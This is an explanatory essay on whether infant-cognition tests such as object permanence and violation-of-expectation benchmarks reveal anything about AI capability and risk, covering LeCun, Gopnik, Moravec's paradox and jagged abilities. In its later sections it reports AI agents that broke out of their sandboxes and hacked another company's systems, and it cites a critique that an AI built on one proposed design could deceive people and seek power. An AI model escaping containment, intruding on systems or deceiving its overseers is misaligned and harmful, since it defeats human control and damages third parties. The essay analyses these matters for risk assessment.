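# Whether comparing AI with infants tells us anything about its capability and risk

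## How infants are tested and how the tests were given to machines

Psychologists have spent decades devising tests of what babies expect from the physical world, such as whether they think a toy still exists once a cloth covers it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since turned many of these tests into benchmarks, fixed sets of items used to score AI systems. An infant yardstick is any test or milestone from infant research that someone uses to judge an AI system. Most concern intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects move, block, support and hide one another.

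Researchers are interested in the comparison because AI systems do not acquire abilities in the same order as children. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) noted in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that AI systems often surpassed people at language, coding and mathematics yet struggled with common-sense physics. They saw this as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks trivial for living things can be very hard for machines, and vice versa.

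A system can prove hard theorems and still fail a test that a five-month-old passes. The failure might reflect a gap that underlies everything else the system does, or it might be a quirk of the test. The gap might also be real but make little difference to what the system can achieve or the harm it could cause. Choosing among these readings requires some knowledge of how infants and machines are tested.

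### Searching for a hidden toy

Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested infants for it by covering an attractive toy with a cloth and watching whether they reached for it. Younger infants did not try to retrieve the toy, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. From about 9 months, infants pulled the cloth away and took the toy.

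Piaget concluded that for the younger infants the toy had ceased to exist. On this account, a young infant treats an object as an extension of its own actions and expects that repeating the action will bring the object back. His evidence was that younger infants gave up when the repeated action failed, whereas older infants whose ball had rolled behind a cushion lifted the cushion, pulled it aside or groped behind it. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a mistake that even the older infants make. At 9 months they search correctly when an object disappears at one place, but when it then disappears at a second place, they often go back to the first.

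However, an infant who knows where the toy is might still fail a search test, because the infant must first lift the cloth in order to grasp the toy. Piaget himself observed such two-step sequences starting at about 9 months.

### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, designed an experiment that did not require infants to reach for anything. Each infant sat on a parent's lap facing a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor, hinged so it could swing up and over like a drawbridge.

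The experimenters first familiarised each infant with the screen. With no box on the stage, it swung back and forth through 180 degrees until the infant lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenters counted an infant as habituated once its looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half or less of what it had been over the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

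The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen, gave the infant two short looks at it, and showed two events in alternation, normally three times each:

- In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees where it touched the box, and swung back down.
- In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and carried on through the full 180 degrees as though nothing stood in its way. When it swung back, the box was standing where it had been before.

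The illusion depended on a one-way mirror. When the screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of a second, identical stage with no box on it.

The experimenters measured how long the infant looked. Two observers watched the infant through peepholes and pressed a button whenever the infant looked at the display. They could not see the stage and did not know the order of the events. Their records agreed 93% of the time on average.

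The design is strong largely because the familiarisation used a 180-degree movement. The impossible event repeated this movement, which had already bored the infants, while the possible event showed a new, shorter one. An infant who did not take the hidden box into account should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the 21 infants, aged five months and 12 days on average, looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials, whichever event they saw first (p = 0.0004, meaning that if the infants had no real preference, a difference at least this large would turn up about four times in ten thousand).

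Perhaps infants just find a 180-degree swing more interesting to watch. To check, the experimenters ran 22 other infants through the same procedure with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. Both swings were now possible, and these infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). Those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it, but only in the first pair of trials.

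Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to stay where it was and solid things not to pass through each other. The result depends on both expectations. An infant who remembered the box but thought screens could pass through boxes would have had no reason to be surprised, so a failure on this test would not have shown which expectation was missing. The researchers thought the most likely reason younger infants do not search under Piaget's cloth was that they cannot yet chain two actions together.

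In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the method with younger babies and found that those as young as three and a half months looked longer at the impossible event. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) attributed the looking times to infants' preferences for novel and familiar displays rather than to object permanence.

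The general method, called violation of expectation, is to show the viewer a possible and an impossible event and check which one surprises them. Infants appear to have object permanence about five months earlier in these tests than in tests where they must search for a hidden object by hand. The same child can therefore appear to have or lack an ability, depending on what else the test requires.

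### Core knowledge and the ages at which it shows

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three experimenters of 1985, went on to develop the theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants start with a few early systems for understanding the world. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six, which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In her account, these systems work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they also deal in things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind a reach. Spelke also argues that the systems are ancient, since newly hatched chicks show some of the same expectations about objects, and that they keep working unnoticed in adults.

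One proposal, which Spelke finds useful, is that the object system might work like the physics engine of a video game. The engine takes the position, size and motion of each object and computes where everything will be a moment later. A process that repeated this computation would keep track of objects that have gone out of view.

Core knowledge has some surprising limits. In one experiment that Spelke describes, 10-month-olds watched a toy duck and a child's shoe emerge one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed, but they did not use the difference to infer that there were two objects. Infants did expect two objects when there were two screens with a visible gap between them. They seem to count objects by where they are and how they move, rather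 than by what kind of thing they are.

The system for agents covers the expectation that people and animals act to achieve goals. The psychologist Amanda Woodward tested this by repeatedly showing 6-month-olds a hand reaching for one of two objects until they lost interest. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* recounts that she then swapped the objects' positions, and the hand reached either for the old object in its new place or for the new object in the old place. Infants of about this age expect the hand to reach for the same object as before. According to Spelke, 3-month-olds do not expect this, but they can learn a particular person's goal if the evidence is clear enough. They also expect people to act efficiently. After watching someone reach over a barrier for an object that lights up when touched, 3-month-olds look longer if the person still takes the roundabout path once the barrier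 is gone.

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) sets out a rough timetable of when infants develop physical expectations, as a basis for testing machines. The table below combines it with the findings above.

| Expectation | Meaning | Rough age in looking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Objects still exist when out of sight | 2–4 months (about 9 months by hand search) |
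| Continuity | Objects move along unbroken paths and do not jump from place to place | 2–4 months |
| Solidity | Solid objects do not pass through each other | 3½–5 months |
| Goal-reading | Agents act efficiently towards goals | 3 months in simple cases, about 6 months for reaching |
| Support | Objects need something under them to stay up | 6 months |
| Gravity and inertia | Unsupported things fall; moving things do not change course by themselves | 8–10 months |
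| Shape constancy | Rigid objects keep their shape | 10–12 months |

These are the ages at which experiments have detected each expectation, which may have begun earlier. According to Spelke's theory, some are present at birth.

### From looking time to prediction error

Violation of expectation suits machines fairly well, because the viewer needs neither hands nor language. Riochet and colleagues rebuilt the method with films from a game engine. Their films for object permanence come in sets of four. In each film, one or two objects stand on a surface, a screen rises to hide them and then drops, and one or two objects remain. The film is possible if the number stays the same and impossible if it changes. The impossible films contain the same frames as the possible ones, joined differently, so a system has to connect what came before the screen with what came after and cannot succeed by spotting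 something odd in a single image. The researchers varied the difficulty by making the change in plain view or behind the screen, and by altering the number of objects and how they moved.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) kept the sets of four and used more realistic scenes. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear. The logic is close to that of the 1985 control experiment, in which moving the box aside made an impossible swing possible.

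Giving these tests to a machine also requires a substitute for looking time. For video prediction models, which are trained to predict hidden or future parts of videos, researchers use the size of the model's errors. Some of these models predict pixels. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA, predict internal features, which are the numbers a neural network uses to summarise what a stretch of video contains. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos with blocks masked out by predicting the features of the missing blocks, and this tends to discard unpredictable fine visual detail.

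To test V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues gave it the opening frames of a clip, had it predict the features of the frames that followed, and compared the prediction with the features of the real frames:

surprise at time *t* = ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean that one takes the difference between each pair of numbers, ignores the sign, and adds the differences up. The calculation slides along the film, and the average over all positions is the film's surprise score, a number for how badly the model predicted the video. Researchers then compare the two films of a matched pair. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the simplest form of the comparison:

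*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

Here *E* is the model's average prediction error on each film. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, a model that has learned to predict its return should make a larger error than on the matching film in which the ball reappears. *S* is then positive, and the pair counts as correct. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the chance level is 50%.

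Matching matters because prediction error also depends on how complicated a scene is. A crowded film in which nothing impossible happens can produce more error than a simple film in which a ball vanishes. This makes it harder to judge films one at a time, a task for which Garrido and colleagues found that a film's highest error at any moment worked better than its average error. The experiments in *LeWorldModel* (2026), run in three simulated environments, compared a model's surprise when an object abruptly changed colour with its surprise when an object jumped to a random place. Only the jump breaks the continuity of motion, and the colour change is a visual disturbance included for comparison.

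"Surprise" is a technical term here. A large error shows that the video differed from the model's prediction, not whether the model feels anything.

### Asking a language model

Multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text, answer in text. They do not predict the next frames in a way researchers could check, so researchers ask them about the event. Garrido and colleagues showed these models both films of a pair, told them that one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Bordes and colleagues showed one film at a time and asked whether it was plausible, wording the question several ways because answers can change with the wording. *GRASP* (2023), an earlier benchmark for these models, also contrasts plausible and implausible scenes. It covers gravity, collision and inertia as well as permanence, continuity and solidity.

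Other benchmarks replace violation of expectation with something more like an exam. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,503 questions for *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, covering 12 abilities from object permanence to mechanical reasoning. To test object permanence, they show the model a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups. The model then picks the ball's location from a list of answers, so the chance level depends on the length of the list.

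Infants and video prediction models receive no instructions when their looking time or prediction error is measured. A language model that is asked a question has to understand it, take in the relevant frames and put its answer into words, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. Piaget's search test had the same difficulty, since an infant could know that a hidden object was there and still fail to reach for it. Riochet and colleagues noted that their own method has the converse problem, because a system could have excellent physical expectations as measured by prediction error and fail to connect them with language. They therefore compared their benchmark to unit testing in software, where engineers check one component at a time and a pass does not guarantee that the whole program works.

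### Three claims that need separate evidence

In the debate over AI risk, a dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons or automating AI research. Jaggedness is unevenness in a system's abilities compared with the usual human pattern. For example, a person who can prove a theorem can also say which cup a ball is under, but an AI system may be able to do only the proof. The capability floor is how well a system performs on the tasks it does worst.

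Suppose a language model is given a film of a ball vanishing behind a screen and classifies the film as normal. An argument from this failure to a conclusion about risk may rely on three claims, which people often make together.

Interpreting a test result assumes that the test measures the ability it is named for, which psychologists call construct validity. A model that fails a test of object permanence may lack object permanence, or it may never have received the decisive frames. Garrido and colleagues point out that some commercial models cut a video down to one frame per second before processing it. Further tests of the same ability, with different demands and good controls, can help distinguish between these explanations.

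A separate claim is that the ability matters for general competence. Li and colleagues assume this when they describe core knowledge as underpinning advanced reasoning. The claim is plausible for children, who understand object permanence long before they learn algebra. But the order in which children acquire abilities does not show what an AI system needs, particularly one that learned mostly from text. Testing the claim for AI would mean checking whether systems that do badly on the infant tests also do badly at the harder tasks that supposedly depend on the ability.

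Whether the ability matters for danger is a separate question, because an ability can be important for general competence without being needed for dangerous tasks. Keeping track of hidden objects is useful to a household robot, but it is much less clear that a program needs this ability to find a flaw in another program's code. Even a valid test of an ability that every robot needs could provide very little evidence about a system's capacity for cyberattack. Finding out would require examining the dangerous tasks themselves to see which steps depend on the missing ability.

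## The case that infant abilities matter for judging AI

Researchers who think infant abilities matter for judging AI mostly agree that current systems lack them, but disagree about what this means for risk. Some argue that a system without the basic abilities of infants and animals is far from general intelligence, so it is too early to fear losing control of it. Others argue that lacking these abilities makes a system dangerous, because it fails in ways people do not foresee.

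### LeCun and the house cat

The best-known advocate of the reassuring view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years at Meta, where he became chief AI scientist. LeCun usually compares AI with a cat rather than a baby, but the argument is the same, since both learn about the physical world without language. On 5 February 2023 he posted that a house cat had more common sense than any large language model.

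A year later, LeCun added some arithmetic in an interview that Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces. A cat has about 800 million neurons with roughly 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. LeCun treated a connection as equivalent to a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.8 trillion in total. If size determined ability, GPT-4 should have been about as clever as a cat. LeCun thought it fell well short and concluded that the field was missing "something conceptually big".

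The linguist Mark Liberman replied on Language Log that a biological connection is much more complicated than a parameter. If so, GPT-4 may have been effectively far smaller than a cat's brain, and size could be what it lacked after all. A reader of the blog pointed out, in LeCun's favor, that much of a cat's brain handles movement, sight and hearing, which leaves less of it for reasoning than its total size would suggest.

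LeCun drew the conclusion about risk in 2024. In May, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI urged people to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. LeCun answered that this was hardly urgent when nobody had even "the beginning of a hint" of how to build something cleverer than a house cat. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts. He credited cats with four things that he said the leading AI models lacked:

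- a mental model of the physical world
- persistent memory
- some ability to reason
- a capacity for planning

He said models only seemed to reason because they could repeat so much that they had memorised. TechSpot reported that, in the same interview, he said people were impressed because they are used to fluent speakers being smart, but language models can be fluent without being smart.

The model of the physical world is the most important item on the list, because LeCun thinks planning depends on it. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, give his definition of a world model. It takes the state of the world at one moment and an action someone might take, and predicts the next state:

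state at time *t* + imagined action → state at time *t* + 1

A system with such a model can plan by starting from a goal and searching for a series of actions predicted to achieve it, even in a situation it hasn't encountered before. Infants' expectations about objects look like parts of such a world model. For example, the five-month-olds who watched the rotating screen seemed to have predicted that it would stop at the box.

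In a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Do current AI models have a congenital learning disability*, LeCun also suggested that people and animals learn enormous amounts of background knowledge by watching, with very little trial and error, and that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense.

### What LeCun says in 2026

LeCun told James Manyika, a Google executive, that he had no doubt machines would one day match humans in every domain, but that current systems did not come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He has since left Meta to build what he thinks is missing. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, wrote that his company, AMI Labs, had raised a reported $1 billion to develop world models, and that LeCun told an audience in Paris in July that language models would not lead to real intelligence.

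A calculation about four-year-olds has largely replaced the earlier comparison with a cat. The Chinese technology site IT之家 set it out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a 30 November article on an interview with LeCun. Language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which takes about three bytes to store. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about two megabytes of data a second.

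| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60–90 terabytes |
| Four-year-old | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | about 115 terabytes |

LeCun estimates that a child has taken in about 100 terabytes of data through sight alone, roughly as much as the largest models take in from nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

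The calculation supports a weaker conclusion than this. It counts raw bytes, but most of what a child sees each second closely resembles what it saw the second before, so the same number of bytes need not carry the same amount of information. The calculation also does not apply directly to multimodal models, which are trained on more than text.

LeCun's statements about risk in October 2026 were as firm as those he made in 2024, but some of his reasons had changed. On 1 October, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a run of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called them "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. In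 Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said that AI only replayed what humanity already knew, except in mathematics and software development.

Both statements weaken the link between infant abilities and risk. In 2024 LeCun reassured people that the systems were too limited to be a threat. If safety depends on well-built sandboxes, it depends on how carefully companies work, and a system can be worth containing even if it doesn't understand that a hidden toy still exists. The exception for software also matters because cyberattacks exploit software.

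### Gopnik's golem and stone soup

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, also thinks fears of runaway AI are misplaced, for a somewhat different reason. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, a July 2026 essay in The Humanist Review, she explains the remaining limits of AI through three stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child.

An article from the John Templeton Foundation describes how Gopnik also used the golem and stone soup stories at a Los Angeles event that the foundation supported. A golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life and then cannot control. Gopnik thinks many people imagine AI as a golem, a super-intelligent agent that will take over, but that the story does not fit current systems. In the stone soup story, travellers claim they can make soup from stones, but the soup turns out well because villagers add carrots, onions and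 chicken. Language models, on this account, are useful because millions of people wrote the material they draw on and others labelled data and rated answers. In an earlier piece that Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik called such models "cultural technologies" and grouped them with writing, libraries and internet search engines.

In Gopnik's account, children imitate what others know, as models do, but they also innovate by finding out new things. Her team at Berkeley built an online experiment around this difference, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2023). Four-year-olds saw on-screen machines that lit up only when certain combinations of virtual blocks were on them, and different machines followed different rules. The team wanted to compare the children with AI models on simple problems that neither had met before. At the Los Angeles event, Gopnik said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking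 of something new, adults are less good, and large models are "terrible".

This tests whether a learner can investigate an unfamiliar thing and revise its beliefs, which is a different ability from object permanence. A model could pass every looking-time test and still do badly at it. Gopnik has also said she would change her mind if a system explored the real world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. She said that would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old.

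Her conclusion about risk is also narrower than LeCun's. Some guests in Los Angeles worried that she was underestimating the danger. She replied that she did not mean to play down the stakes, since printing and other cultural technologies had upended societies before. She objected that the golem story distracts from problems that need legislation, such as who is liable for misinformation and how much power a few companies hold.

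### The reassuring argument, premise by premise

LeCun has not published the argument as a formal series of premises, but his statements fit together as follows. The note after each premise gives the evidence that could test it.

1. Infants and many animals have a model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan. Experiments can test this, and the looking-time studies support the part about objects.
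2. Current AI systems lack these abilities. Benchmarks can test this for intuitive physics, and records of what AI agents do over long tasks can test it for memory and planning.
3. Making language models larger will not supply the missing abilities, so researchers need a different design. Successive generations of models can test this.
4. A system without these abilities cannot be generally intelligent. This is partly a matter of definition. Evidence can test a more specific version, that such a system cannot do advanced reasoning.
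5. Only a generally intelligent system could escape human control. Incidents and studies of dangerous tasks can test this in part, but nobody can test it fully in advance.
6. The new design is a long way off and will arrive gradually, which leaves time to make it safe. This is a forecast, and only the passage of time can settle it.

The argument that fear of losing control of AI is premature depends on all six premises. If one is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the comparison with cats and infants no longer supports it.

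The specific version of premise 4 faces an apparent counterexample. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed that the steps were valid. Repeating memorised text could not have produced a proof that nobody had written before. If Claude does lack an infant's grasp of objects, that did not stop it from helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

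The proof also counts against a stronger claim from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. According to IT之家's summary, Zahavy argued that AI systems need to build physical intuition by acting in simulated environments before they derive formulas or write code.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that Alpöge had guided the work for months. Marcus argued that a generally intelligent system would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to steer it. His argument supports the claim that AI still falls short of general intelligence, but not the claim that AI cannot reason.

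LeCun's remarks to Manyika suggest how he might explain the result. He distinguished pure language models, which produce one word after another, from systems in which a model generates many candidate answers and a second component picks the best. He accepts that the latter do a form of reasoning by search. He also noted that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, one can run it and check it. That would explain why he makes an exception for mathematics and software. But frontier companies can combine language models with search, checkers and other tools. Even if LeCun is right about pure language models, that would tell us little about the systems people use.

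The Hugging Face incident may be a counterexample to premise 5. Software agents left the place where people meant to keep them and broke into another company's systems, without the general intelligence that the premise requires. There was no takeover, and LeCun may be right that leaky sandboxes explain the incident. The incident doesn't undermine the premise if "escaping control" means only a permanent takeover, but it makes the premise doubtful if the phrase includes intrusions that people later stop.

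Premise 6 is odd coming from LeCun, who is trying to develop the new design. If AMI Labs succeeds, its systems will have the abilities whose absence was supposed to make fear premature. He answers that the new systems will be safe by design. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed the abilities he wanted, including intuitive physics learned from video, and said the systems should be controllable by design rather than through fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct a language model's behaviour.

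Critics doubt that LeCun has such a design. His published proposal includes an "intrinsic cost" module, which sets what the system tries to minimise and therefore its ultimate goals. According to *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a system built on the paper's sketch of this module would probably be indifferent to human welfare and would have reasons to deceive people and seek power. Nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that avoids this in a system competent enough to do scientific research. If that is right, AI's lack of infant abilities gives people time to solve the problem, and how much time depends on how fast researchers like LeCun make progress.

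Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, said he hoped LeCun was right, but that protecting the public should not be left to competing companies and governments had to be involved.

### Missing basics as a hazard

Luca Weihs and Ani Kembhavi of the Allen Institute for AI draw a more worried conclusion from the same gap. They helped create InfLevel, a benchmark of infant-level physical reasoning on which the models of the time did poorly. In *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, they ask how anyone could trust a model to drive a car without evidence that it reliably understands that objects out of view still exist. They warn that the models that might one day drive our cars may not understand that they cannot drive through a brick wall.

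A car maker can test directly whether its software keeps track of a cyclist who passes behind a van, and a film of a ball and a screen adds little to that test. But road tests cover only the situations that engineers thought of or happened to meet. A system that had learned about cyclists and vans separately might pass every test on both and still fail with a horse behind a hedge. Infants expect any hidden object to persist, even a kind they have never seen. Infant tests are useful here if they can show whether a system has that general expectation or only a collection of special cases.

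The danger also depends on what people assume. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also count to nine, so people rarely check. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, cite findings that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, made mistakes on questions as simple as one-digit counting while solving problems that challenge professional mathematicians. A user who expected the model to be like a person in this respect would have trusted it on simple questions that it could get wrong. LeCun describes a similar limitation of language models. Developers train them on common questions, he says, but there are always rarer ones, and a system that seemed amazingly smart can then appear not to know something very basic.

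Luo and colleagues attribute these failures to what they describe as the difference between growing up and scaling up. They argue that this difference explains two puzzles. One is Moravec's paradox, that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models. The other is a lack of robustness, where a model may solve a difficult problem and then fail when someone changes a small detail.

Children build complex abilities on simpler ones. A young child who sees two rows with the same number of coins may say the more spread-out row has more. Later the child learns that rearranging things does not change how many there are, and arithmetic builds on that. Learning physics at school likewise relies on object permanence and the sense that things move continuously, which children acquire in infancy. Developers of language models instead increase data and computing power, and the models pick up their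 abilities from text in no such order. According to Luo and colleagues, a model can therefore acquire a complex skill without the simple one that supports it in people, and the skill then works on familiar problems but fails when the details change.

Their main evidence is a benchmark by Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper. Models came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children can do at about six or seven. But the models failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at about three. Larger models did no better at this than smaller ones.

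Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a weak point, because it assumes that complex abilities depend on simple ones in language models as they do in people. They note that many philosophers and scientists think it likely that quite different systems can achieve robust reasoning in different ways. If so, a model could reason reliably without the simple abilities that infants have.

Luo and colleagues disagree with LeCun about the remedy. They see nothing in the design of current models that rules out core knowledge, and they propose to teach it with large amounts of artificial training data modelled on the tasks psychologists give children. LeCun thinks the design itself has to change, so that models predict abstract features of a scene instead of every word or pixel. If ordinary multimodal language models learned the basics from the right data, Luo and colleagues would be right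 and LeCun's third premise would be false.

### What each view predicts

If the reassuring view is right, language models should keep failing tests of infant abilities as they get larger, and world models trained on video should be the first to pass. Systems that fail these tests should also be unable to plan over long periods in unfamiliar situations. Serious incidents should be traceable to careless engineering, and better engineering should prevent repeats even as the systems become more capable.

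If the hazard view is right, models that do worse on simple abilities should lose more accuracy when someone alters the details of a harder problem in the same domain. A model that cannot keep track of hidden objects, for example, should lose more accuracy on altered mechanics problems than on altered grammar problems. Mistakes should also surprise users most often on tasks that look trivial. The most informative test would be to train a model on the simple abilities alone and see whether its performance on the complex ones becomes steadier. If it does not, the complex abilities probably did not depend on the simple ones.

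The two views also respond differently to the same news.

| Finding | Reassuring view | Hazard view |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps failing infant tests while its other abilities grow | Loss of control remains distant | Danger rises, because people hand more work to systems with hidden gaps |
| AI comes to pass the infant tests | A main reason for calm disappears | Surprising failures should become rarer |
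| AI fails infant tests but plans and acts alone for long periods | Counts against it | Fits if the systems often fail in surprising ways, and counts against it if they are reliable |
| Training in the basics makes AI steadier at hard tasks | Supports the importance of the basics, but says little about control | Strong support |

A rising score on an infant benchmark should therefore worry someone who relied on LeCun's argument but reassure someone who shares Weihs and Kembhavi's concern. A person can hold both views, because a system too limited to take over could still cause an accident, such as driving into a wall.

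## The case that infant yardsticks mislead

LeCun and the researchers who fear hidden gaps disagree about risk, but both treat a failed infant test as a sign of something important about the whole system. Other researchers dispute this inference. Some argue that machines acquire abilities in a different order from children, so a low score on an infant test is poor evidence of what a system can do on other tasks. Others think AI researchers should keep infant psychologists' experimental methods but drop the developmental milestones.

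### Moravec's paradox

The first argument goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both superbly without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and find it tiring. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is in itself. Engineers have more trouble matching people at the older skills because evolution has refined those skills far more.

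In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) describes a clerk doing sums. Most of the clerk's work is suppressing everything else the brain is doing, such as noticing the smell of the ink, the feel of the chair and the noise down the hall. A few cogwheels in a seventeenth-century calculator could add better than a person because they had no other activity to suppress.

Infant yardsticks mostly test skills that evolved long ago, some of which even newly hatched chicks seem to have. If Moravec was right, machines should acquire these skills late, and a machine could still fail tests of object permanence long after becoming good at mathematics.

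In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) proposed that a skill is hard to copy if it is old and being better at it brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. He thought age alone was not enough, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Such selection leaves people nearly equal at the skill, and people tend to judge a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. He therefore suggested a rough rule that AI will sooner automate tasks on which the best people far outperform the typical person after the same amount of training.

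In December 2024 he used this reasoning to forecast that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before plumbing or surgery. Less than two years later, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which fits the forecast. By the same reasoning, object permanence should be among the later things machines master, because nearly all healthy infants come to expect hidden objects to persist.

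In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Researchers instead focus on tasks where people and machines differ, and rarely discuss those that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relationship whether or not one exists across all tasks. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a similar objection and adds that, as technology improves, a few problems pass briefly through the range where people and machines perform comparably.

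Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. He thinks people who now count on robotics staying hard are taking false comfort.

Narayanan's objection works against the strong form of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. It also applies to lists of things that babies can do and AI cannot, since people compile such lists by looking for failures. But the case against infant yardsticks depends only on a weaker claim, which the objection does not refute, that how hard tasks are for people is an unreliable guide to how hard they are for machines.

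### The ladder from preschooler to PhD

In 2000 Moravec still expected robots to progress in a natural order, from the brainpower of a guppy to that of a lizard, then a small mammal, then a primate, with humanlike reasoning added last. He doubted that anyone could build a mind by starting with reasoning and adding perception later. He also predicted that reasoning programs would continue to lack common sense, even of the verbal kind, for decades. Developers of language models have since started with text, which is close to the approach he doubted.

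A more recent version of the ladder uses school years. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in four years the company's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities with GPT-2 to a smart high-schooler's with GPT-4. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year and developers were turning chatbots into agents. A critique in Lawfare listed the high-schooler comparison as the first of his leaps of faith.

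Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the same comparison in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She called the vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's chart, with its preschoolers and high-schoolers, her least favourite of all time. Her counterexample was a group of models from 2024 that scored around 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions written so that a web search would not answer them, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would manage the lines within a year and still be nowhere near answering the PhD-level questions, so the models' combination of abilities does not match that of a child at any age.

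Developmental milestones work for children because their abilities improve together, so a doctor who sees a child reach one milestone on time can reasonably expect the neighbouring ones. In a post quoted by Metz (2026) in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, wrote that many human abilities are highly correlated and rise together "from birth to adulthood". With AI, he wrote, some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and it is not always obvious which is which.

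Toner suggested several things that decide the order for machines instead:

- **Checking.** Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, such as mathematics and code. Nobody can do this as easily for business strategy.
- **Context.** A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model. Toner's colleague who manages research grants relies on clumsy web portals, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to phone, and little of that fits into a prompt.
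- **Opponents.** A scientist's assistant works with people who want it to succeed, whereas a military system faces people trying to trick it.
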